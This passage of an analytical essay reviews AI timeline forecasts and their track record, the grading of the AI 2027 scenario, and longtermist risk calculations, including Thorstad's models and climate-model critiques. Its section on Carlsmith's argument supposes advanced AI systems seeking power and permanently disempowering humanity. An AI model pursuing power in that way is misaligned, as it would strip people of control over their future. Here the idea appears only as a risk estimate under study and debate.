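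In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the wait was 21 months rather than the roughly 30 years the researchers had expected.

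Fortune (2026) traces a run of mathematical results by AI systems from mid-2025, when they solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question in algebra.

Forecasters who could revise their answers did not always move in the right direction. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asks when an AI working independently will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of a date before 2030. By June 2026, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance before 2030 had fallen to 27%, even though AI had become much better at mathematics in the meantime. Only 17 people had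 made forecasts by then, so one or two newcomers could have caused the change. The forecasts also have to allow for journal publication, which can take years.

LEAP's experts did better, although their question was easier. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quartile of experts put it at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30%. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

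A common way to score such probabilities is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table counts the Navier–Stokes solution as correct.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 81% by 2040 | (1 − 0.81)² = 0.04 |
| 30% by 2040 | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |
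| 7% by the end of 2027 | (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86 |

Todd's score is the worst, but he had the shortest deadline, and a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration. He calls his estimate "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

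The miss makes the other dates in the AI Impacts surveys harder to trust. In December 2024, the median for a leading mathematics problem was 2054, while the median for machines outdoing people at every task was 2042. The two dates can be reconciled, since a machine could be better than any mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved. But a 28-year error in the first date makes it hard to regard the second as a considered judgement. It is much less clear how far the second date should move. Computers can check mathematical proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to produce them, but the same is not true of most jobs.

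### The grading of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made predictions in *AI 2027* that can be graded month by month. They tried to be as concrete as possible so that other people could argue with the details. They have since compared the scenario with events by estimating a *pace of progress* for each quantity. If the scenario has something happening after 12 months and it takes 16, the pace is 75%.

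In early 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65%. In August, it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from changes in method, because the group had dropped its older predictions about test scores and computing power from the comparison.

The overall figure also depends on how the group averages. In the first grading, the pace was 58% to 66% with categories of prediction weighted equally, but 75% (mean) or 84% (median) with individual predictions weighted equally. The group preferred to weight categories equally because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, though this made the forecast look less accurate.

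Some developments matched or outpaced the scenario. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* also correctly predicted that AI would be automating much of coding by early 2026, and it put the leading Chinese company about six months behind, close to the seven-month gap that the group measured.

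Other predictions failed. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a priority, and the leading American company can protect itself from insiders and the best criminal hackers. Neither has happened. The biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey the group chose to measure this showed no change, though the group thinks that attention did grow and that the survey was a poor measure. The pace was also unusually low for the uplift that AI gives to software research at AI companies. This is partly because the group now thinks the uplift was lower at the start of the scenario than it believed at the time, and an overestimated starting point makes later progress look slower.

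The group uses the pace to correct its forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. We can then write

months from April 2025 = 20 / pace

At the ends of the group's range, this gives 22 and 29 months, or February 2027 and late August 2027. This extremely simple model has one fitted number and assumes that the pace so far will continue, although the hardest part of the scenario, in which AI takes over research, had not begun.

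*AI 2027* used 2027 because its authors thought it the single most likely year. Their medians were later, so the accuracy of the scenario has to be judged separately from the accuracy of their probabilities. If the Automated Coder does arrive in 2027, the scenario will have been slightly too fast, but Lifland's median at the time will have been too slow. His model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone, and he moved this to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth and was glad he had made the adjustment. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his colleagues put more than even odds on an AI in 2027 that could replace human researchers altogether, which would mean the adjustment had made his forecast worse.

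Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved back and forth. His date went from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, and early in 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates earlier again, as the forecasting company FutureSearch observed. By November, Mother Jones was quoting his view that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all". These changes show how much a few months of results can alter the forecasts of even someone with a detailed model. They do not show that he was careless, since each followed new evidence.

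### How far a track record of this kind can be trusted

Few forecasts have been scored, and those few are not fully independent. Test scores, time horizons and revenue all rise faster when AI improves faster, so ten forecasts that were too low may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress. Almost all the scored forecasts also come from 2025 and 2026, when progress was fast. Anyone who habitually expects more progress than other people would have scored well in those years, whether or not they understood why progress was fast. A slow period would probably have favoured the superforecasters.

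Superforecasters made the same kind of error earlier, in the 2022 tournament, when they expected the largest training run to cost far less than it soon did. This suggests a tendency to underestimate AI and not just bad luck. But the earlier error also comes from a period when AI was improving quickly, so it doesn't show how well the same people would forecast in a slowdown.

Many of the scores also come from people with a stake in them. Todd scored himself, and the *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario. Both published their failures, and anyone can check a revenue figure. Outsiders have more trouble checking decisions about which predictions to count, how to combine them and whether a vague one came true. In the first grading, the choice of average changed the pace by almost 20 percentage points. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential models and compare their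 predictions with outcomes, as researchers in other fields do.

They also doubt that success on short, precise questions carries over to long, vague ones. Someone well calibrated about next year's test scores might be badly calibrated about AGI. There is also no evidence on whose judgement deserves more weight. AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, cited in the review, could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

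Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and predictions of a specific date as weak ones. They also rate the shift towards earlier dates as robust, because surveys, markets and models have all moved that way. That seems too generous, since survey respondents, prediction-market bettors and modellers all watch the same AI systems improve and read many of the same reports. The first two groups also read the modellers' forecasts. Their agreement is good evidence that AI has improved faster than most people expected, but weaker evidence about when AI will become transformative, because a shared mistake would shift all their forecasts in the same direction.

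The results so far are a reason for caution about inferring economic effects from test scores. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do in 2026 but correctly predicted that it would hardly affect GDP or employment by then. Someone who had predicted the test scores correctly and assumed that large economic effects would follow at once would have been wrong. These comparisons test the link between test scores and economic effects less than any other part of the forecast.

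## Estimates used to set longtermist priorities

Longtermists had to decide how much to spend on reducing the risks of transformative AI before they could know whether forecasts of it were right. To compare AI with other causes, they also had to estimate how likely it was to cause an *existential catastrophe*, an event such as human extinction that destroys most of the future's potential value, and how far extra money or work would lower that probability.

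### Comparing causes

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, often rank causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. If we define these in the right units, their product is the good that an extra dollar does:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Longtermist priorities depend partly on estimates of a cause's scale, tractability and neglectedness. In an invented example, AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe and people spend $50 million a year on reducing it, so an extra $1 million increases spending by 2%. If each 1% increase removes 0.1% of the risk, the extra money removes 0.2% of it, or 0.02 percentage points. If AI poses only a 1% risk, the same money removes 0.002 points, and an equally tractable cause with a 2% risk and the same spending should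 come first.

Anyone can roughly count current spending, but tractability is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how often past work prevented a catastrophe that has never happened. Scale depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which for AI depends partly on when transformative AI arrives.

### Round numbers from Ord and Karnofsky

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 6 for all risks together. These estimates are informal, because Ord discussed the evidence at length but did not calculate the numbers from it. He warned that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

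Errors of that size can't move nuclear war above AI, since their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but they could reverse the order of AI and pandemics. If the estimate for AI is three times too high and the one for pandemics is three times too low, the true risks are 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 10 for pandemics.

In *AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) drew on surveys of researchers and on his Open Philanthropy colleagues' models, which were based on brain computation, base rates and long-run growth. He arrived at the three round probabilities mentioned earlier without using a formula to combine these sources. The probabilities rise from more than 10% by 2036 to about two thirds by 2100.

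The first of these is almost the same as his 2016 estimate of at least 10% within 20 years. His colleagues had done several years of modelling since then. Davidson's base rates gave 8% by 2036, and Bio Anchors gave 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, so neither was a strong reason to change the number. Perhaps the original guess was a good one, but the foundation first gave AI high priority for reasons other than these models.

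### The price of a future life

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) estimates how much good a donation would do. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites their estimate that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life they could be expected to save. Asteroids are an unusually easy case because astronomers can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth.

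For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 10^−5. The calculation is then

cost per life = spending / (reduction in risk × number of future lives)

One of their lower figures for future lives is 10^14, which assumes ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. The cost is then 10^9 / (10^−5 × 10^14), or $1 per life. If people settle the solar system, there could be 10^27 lives, and the cost falls to a ten-trillionth of a dollar. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life with malaria bed nets costs about $5,000.

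Both important inputs to this decomposed estimate are judgements. Greaves and MacAskill chose the figure for the reduction in risk because it seemed cautious, and no study has measured what $1 billion would achieve. The formula doesn't include a date for the arrival of dangerous systems, but the risk reduction figure implicitly depends on one, because spending now does more to prevent a catastrophe if those systems arrive while the work is still relevant.

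### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computation for Open Philanthropy, also made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. Power is useful for almost any goal, so if developers fail to give such systems the right goals, the systems may try to take power from people.

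Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises, all about what happens by 2070, and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He calls the numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

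In 2023, a group of superforecasters estimated the same six probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had already given his own estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (medians) | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 85% |
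| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
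| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The products differ by a factor of about 330, but the first premise, the timeline, accounts for very little of this, since its highest estimate is only 1.3 times its lowest. The superforecasters expected the systems sooner than Carlsmith did. Their risk estimate was much lower mainly because they thought people would probably stop a serious failure before it became a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith's 65% timeline estimate draws on Open Philanthropy's timeline research, so it has more modelling behind it than his other estimates, but the other five premises account for nearly all the disagreement.

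By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, so an earlier timeline can't fully explain the change.

### Whether more premises mean a lower answer

Soares objects that this method tends to give answers that are far too low. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each premise about 50%, an argument with six premises comes out at 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and one with three premises at 1 in 8, whatever the subject. He thinks the later probabilities should often be close to 100%, because if the first few premises have come true, some underlying cause probably makes the others likely too.

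He adds that the same method can make survival look improbable. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and competent researchers. Someone who assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% and multiplies them gets a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He accepts that people may underestimate how closely premises are connected, but points out that combining several premises into one can hide how many things have to go right, or wrong. Some predictions do require a series of separate events, such as somebody winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, and having several parts is no reason to give them a high probability. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since researchers might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than 20 years.

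As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 4.6%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he admits he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six. The superforecasters' answers give Soares some support, since they put the overall risk at 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians isn't generally the same as the median of each forecaster's product.

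But the number of premises explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's estimates multiply to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and his result is still more than ten times Carlsmith's when both use the same format. They disagree about how hard it is to build safe AI and how well governments and companies would respond to a disaster. Soares points to the weak response to COVID-19, while Carlsmith thinks that a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to bans and intense international cooperation.

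### A model in which the level of risk cancels out

Carlsmith's probability does not say how much good it would do to lower the risk. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines this with a simple model that Ord had proposed. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

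With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v / r, which is the value of this century plus everything we can expect after it. The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

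If r is 0.2 and f is 0.1, the risk falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Survival is worth 5 centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 centuries. If r is 0.002, the same 10% cut lowers the risk by 0.0002, but survival is worth 500 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 centuries. When the risk is higher, a given percentage cut prevents more catastrophes, but preventing each one matters less because another will probably follow soon.

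This is awkward for longtermists who believe the risk is very high and reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. In this model, even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps only a little. A 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of that number.

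### A time of perils

The result changes completely if the risk is high now but soon falls, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is now worth 10,000 centuries instead of 5, so the same 10% cut is worth

0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries

Changing one parameter that is set by judgment, the risk after this century, has multiplied the resulting estimate by 2,000. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk stays at 20% throughout the dangerous period.

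| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% daily chance of death. Someone who faces it for a weekend should do a great deal to improve their chances, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

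Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People think it is high now because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Political unity, for example, would give governments a reason to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. For a country with 5% of the world's population, that makes preventing extinction at most 20 times as important.

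However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for the paper. Yet many people who give AI priority expect later risks to be low because they expect AI to end that period. His paper therefore shows how much their case depends on the assumption that later risks will be low, but it does not show that the assumption is wrong.

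### Three omissions

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad finds three things missing from longtermists' calculations. A revised version appeared in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years. He concluded that lowering the risk of catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth at least 10^8 lives. His calculation treats this reduction as a chance that all those people will live, so the reduction has to apply to the total risk over ten million centuries, not the risk in a single century. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists give for this century. The reduction therefore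 requires an enormous drop in risk per century, mostly in centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

Calculations for one kind of catastrophe also tend to leave out all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. On their most favourable figures, this costs 12.5 cents per year of life. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to $50 because something else will probably kill the people saved. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life, so the two corrections move global health ahead of reducing biological risk. Adding a background risk of only 1% per century, however, makes little difference to most of the original estimates.

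The last omission is low birth rates. Longtermists often assume that a planet will have as many people as it can support, but birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if births worldwide settle at 1.66 per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live.

We can apply these corrections to Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI, keeping the reduction in risk at 10^−5 for $1 billion.

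| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement of the solar system | 10^27 | $0.0000000000001 |
| Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 10^14 | $1 |
| The same, with an extinction risk of 20% per century | 4 × 10^10 | $2,500 |
| Falling birth rates, with no extinction risk | 3 × 10^10 | $3,300 |

In the last two rows, reducing the risk from AI costs roughly as much per life saved as bed nets do. Reducing AI risk is still a good use of money, but no longer overwhelmingly better than the alternatives. Because the assumed reduction in risk is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the calculation can't show whether it is better than bed nets.

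### Replies to Thorstad

The critics mostly accept Thorstad's arithmetic but think he should have allowed for uncertainty about the inputs. *Extinction risk and longtermism* begins with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which the British government's Stern Review used in its analysis of climate change. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at least ten times lower. If each estimate has an even chance of being right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is

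0.5 × 0.999^10,000 + 0.5 × 0.9999^10,000 = 18%

Almost all of this comes from the lower rate. The far future therefore matters if there is a reasonable chance that the risk is low, even if our best guess is that it is high.

The same reply argues that the danger of nuclear war can recur every year, whereas the danger from superintelligence may end if we survive its arrival or if nobody can build it. The reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, such as a well-intentioned superintelligence or settlements in space, will secure humanity's survival permanently.

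Adding this to Thorstad's model has a large effect. If there is a 5% chance that the later risk is 0.01%, and otherwise it stays at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth

0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 10.1 centuries

That is about 100 times the value without the chance of lasting safety. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was just a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low. Using 0.5% would give about 1 century and using 50% about 100 centuries, so the formal model's output is almost proportional to an informal estimate.

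In a discussion of *Three mistakes*, another reader asked why the risk should fall to almost nothing instead of settling at around 1%, as it might with nuclear weapons. At 1% per century, a 10% cut is worth only 2 centuries. A defender of longtermism replied that this was possible, but the decision depends on whether there is any realistic chance of reaching a much safer state. That seems right if we judge by expected value, and it is hard to be very confident that no such state exists.

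The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that the corrections are too small to matter. He assumes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first, which together make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable. A 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy lives reduces the value by another factor of 100. He considers the combined reduction, a factor of 10,000, negligible next to another of Bostrom's estimates, 10^52 future lives.

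This works only because the starting number is so large. Applying the same factor of 10,000 to the table's $1 per life raises the cost to $10,000 per life, twice that of bed nets. So the reply relies on a small probability of an astronomically large population. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and thinks that even 10^52 is too low, because there is some chance of far larger or infinite numbers. More precise inputs would not settle whether anyone should act on the product of a small probability and a huge population.

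One of his readers objected that the case for preventing catastrophes used to be simpler. Dangerous technology threatened a huge number of future people, so making it safer was worthwhile. The new version also assumes that superintelligence is possible, that it can remove every other risk, and that people will then choose to create a very large population. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions has much less reason to prioritize preventing extinction. The reader added that hardly any published calculation for a longtermist project handles these complications well.

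### How timelines enter decisions

A timeline affects both whether to work on AI and what kind of work to do. To estimate its effect on the first decision, we can change the timeline in Carlsmith's argument and leave the other five premises unchanged.

| Source of the timeline | Chance by 2070 | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% |
| Bio Anchors with superforecasters' inputs | 35% | 2.8% |
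| Superforecasters' direct answer in 2022 | 13% | 1.0% |

The comparison is rough because the three timelines are for slightly different milestones. The estimated risk from AI is higher than Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with Carlsmith's own timeline and lower with the other two, but in every row it is at least ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war. A funder comparing risks on scale alone could therefore rank AI above or below pandemics depending on the timeline, but would probably rank it above nuclear war with any of the three.

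The clearest documented case of a funder using a timeline is Open Philanthropy, which gave AI risk a high priority partly because of Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. Davidson's later estimate of 8% would hardly have changed that decision. His more conservative inputs, which gave about 4%, might have lowered the priority but would probably not have ended its work on AI risk.

In September 2022, another longtermist foundation, the FTX Future Fund, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20% and offered $500,000 for an argument that persuaded it to go below 10% or above 45%. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, had a median of 2043 for full automation, or about a 50% chance by that year. The choice of model could therefore have raised the fund's estimate above 45%. But the fund collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and nobody learned how a new probability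 would have changed its grants.

The date of transformative AI matters more once somebody has decided to work on AI. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The commenter focuses on these early dates partly because few people are working on the problem yet, a world that still resembles the present one is easier to plan for, and early arrival seems more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce.

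A hypothetical example shows how this reasoning depends on the timeline. Suppose a year of work does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. For someone who sees a 50% chance of early arrival, the early cases account for 75% of the expected good (1.5 out of 1.5 + 0.5). For someone who sees a 10% chance, they account for only 25% (0.3 out of 0.3 + 0.9). The first person should probably take a job that produces results immediately, while the second might reasonably spend several years in training, like the prospective student in the Multiplier post.

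Experts disagree enough to justify either choice. *Broad Timelines* contrasts the forecasts of Dario Amodei and Ege Erdil. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

In Thorstad's model, this disagreement has little effect on the value of preventing a catastrophe. If AI ends the dangerous period, its arrival date determines how long that period lasts. Extending the period from one century to two lowers the value of a 10% cut in risk from 200 centuries to 160, whereas raising the later risk from 0.01% to 1% lowers it from 200 to 2. A funder who already knows what kind of work to support would therefore learn more from a better estimate of the risk after AI arrives, which timeline models do not provide,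 than from a more precise date.

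## Whether guessed inputs make a model no better than a guess

Anyone who sets priorities with these calculations has to decide how far to trust a result that comes largely from guesses. Climate economists have argued over the same problem for more than a decade, because their models also need inputs that nobody can measure. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement for much longer, and their results favour the formulas.

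### Pindyck's case against climate-economy models

Governments that regulate carbon dioxide need an estimate of the *social cost of carbon*, the harm to society from emitting one more ton. Economists usually calculate it with integrated assessment models, which link emissions to temperature and temperature to lost output. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy.

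His main example is a disagreement between two economists. William Nordhaus put the cost at about $20 a ton or less, and Nicholas Stern put it above $200. If they had swapped inputs, they would more or less have swapped answers. Much of the gap comes from the discount rate, which determines how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future. In the simplest version,

discount rate = δ + η × g

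Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, η reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is how much less we care about people's welfare because they live later. With growth of 2%, Stern's choices (δ near 0, η of 1) give a discount rate of 2%, and Nordhaus's (δ of 1.5%, η of 2) give 5.5%. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's. Since δ is partly an ethical choice, we can't determine it from climate data alone.

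Pindyck also thought that the strength of the feedbacks that determine warming might be unknowable for the foreseeable future, and that modellers had more or less made up the function that relates warming to lost output. He argued that so much freedom lets a modeller get almost any result, and he quoted a colleague who made the same point.

Pindyck also complains that the calculation makes the answer look like knowledge. Metcalf and Stock report in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017) that an American government working group ran three models a total of 150,000 times for each discount rate. The group's central estimate in 2010 was $21 a ton. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), Pindyck objects that such simulations assume we know the right equations and are unsure only about the numbers in them.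 He thinks a simple sensitivity analysis would be more informative. The AI 2027 timelines model supports his view, since all its simulations contained the same bug.

In 2017 Pindyck proposed replacing the models with the combined opinion of a panel of experts, and he tried this in *The social cost of carbon revisited* (2019). He asked experts for the probabilities of different economic outcomes and used their answers to estimate an average cost. This is still a decomposed estimate, because it is calculated from judged numbers. Its advantages are that it has few steps and that its inputs are clearly judgments.

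### What the climate economists replied

The economist John Weyant answered that the uncertainty comes mainly from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, and less from flaws in the models. Experts have the same gaps, so polling them does not remove the uncertainty.

Metcalf and Stock argue that regulators need a number anyway. In 2006 the American agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that estimates of the harm from carbon dioxide varied too widely to use, so it left the harm out, which amounted to valuing it at zero. A federal court ruled in 2008 that this was arbitrary, because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 and zero. Metcalf and Stock would rather treat the official figure as the latest result of a process that keeps revising it.

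In *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, Metcalf and Stock (2015) compared these models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and concluded that the models were the best tool available. One of their criteria was that courts should not find the method arbitrary or politically motivated. That matters a great deal to a government but hardly at all to a private funder, so their conclusion may not apply to both.

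As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggested keeping the models but setting their inputs from a survey of experts. Hadshar did something similar when she put superforecasters' answers into Bio Anchors. Doubt about the size of a cost is not a reason to ignore it, and according to Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, opponents of climate policy had misinterpreted Pindyck's conclusions.

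More modelling has not narrowed the range. In 2013 Pindyck described disagreement ranging from about $10 to $200 a ton. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, a later study that combines published estimates with an expert survey, gives a mean of $283 and a 90% range of $32 to $874. The two ranges measure different things, but the newer one is proportionally wider. The study identified choices that matter, such as whether warming does lasting damage to the economy, and the experts thought researchers had tried too few model structures. Pindyck was right that the models would not settle the number, but they have helped show why it is hard to settle.

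### How far the criticism applies to AI

Users of AI forecasting models have at least as much freedom. With the same equations, the Bio Anchors median was about 2030 using Kokotajlo's inputs and about 2090 using the superforecasters'. These models also lack the support that climate models get from physics. There is no established theory of how long a task an AI must be able to do before it can replace programmers.

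But timeline models have no parameter like δ. Their inputs are facts about the world, even if nobody knows them yet. Evidence also arrives faster, since METR can measure a new AI system within weeks, while economists may wait decades to see how several degrees of warming affect output. Pindyck's criticism therefore applies less strongly to a forecast of AI progress over the next few years than to the longtermist calculations of the value of reducing risk, which depend on ethical choices and on the risk of extinction in later centuries.

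His remedy of surveying experts also looks weaker for AI. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers, changing the wording of the question moved the median date by almost 70 years. A survey replaces the modeller's arbitrary choices with the experts' guesses and the question writer's arbitrary choices.

### Simple formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert predictions with statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did better. Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even very crude formulas can do better than experts.

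One of his studies concerned 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated each student on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes checked how well three facts from their applications predicted these ratings: their entrance exam score, their undergraduate grades and how selective their college had been. He measured this by correlation, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

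| Method of prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's judgement | 0.19 |
| Formula with weights fitted to past students | 0.38 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. Even the best method left more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. But equal weights, which take no statistical skill to choose, beat both the committee and the fitted formula.

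Equal weighting measures each score in units of its typical spread and adds the results. Dawes imagines one applicant with an exam score of 750 and grades averaging 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose the typical spread is 100 points for the exam and 0.3 for grades. The first applicant is then 0.7 units ahead on the exam and 1.3 behind on grades, so the second has the higher total. Most people would struggle to make this comparison in their heads, and would probably weigh the scores differently on different days.

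Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In another study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

The exact weights in a formula often matter little. If two scores are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double and a formula that counts the second one double produce totals with a correlation of 0.80. Researchers have also fitted formulas to an expert's past judgements and used them in place of the expert. In all five comparisons that Dawes lists, the formula predicted the outcomes better than the people it imitated. For example, University of Illinois students' predictions of other students' grades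 had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while formulas that imitated them reached 0.50.

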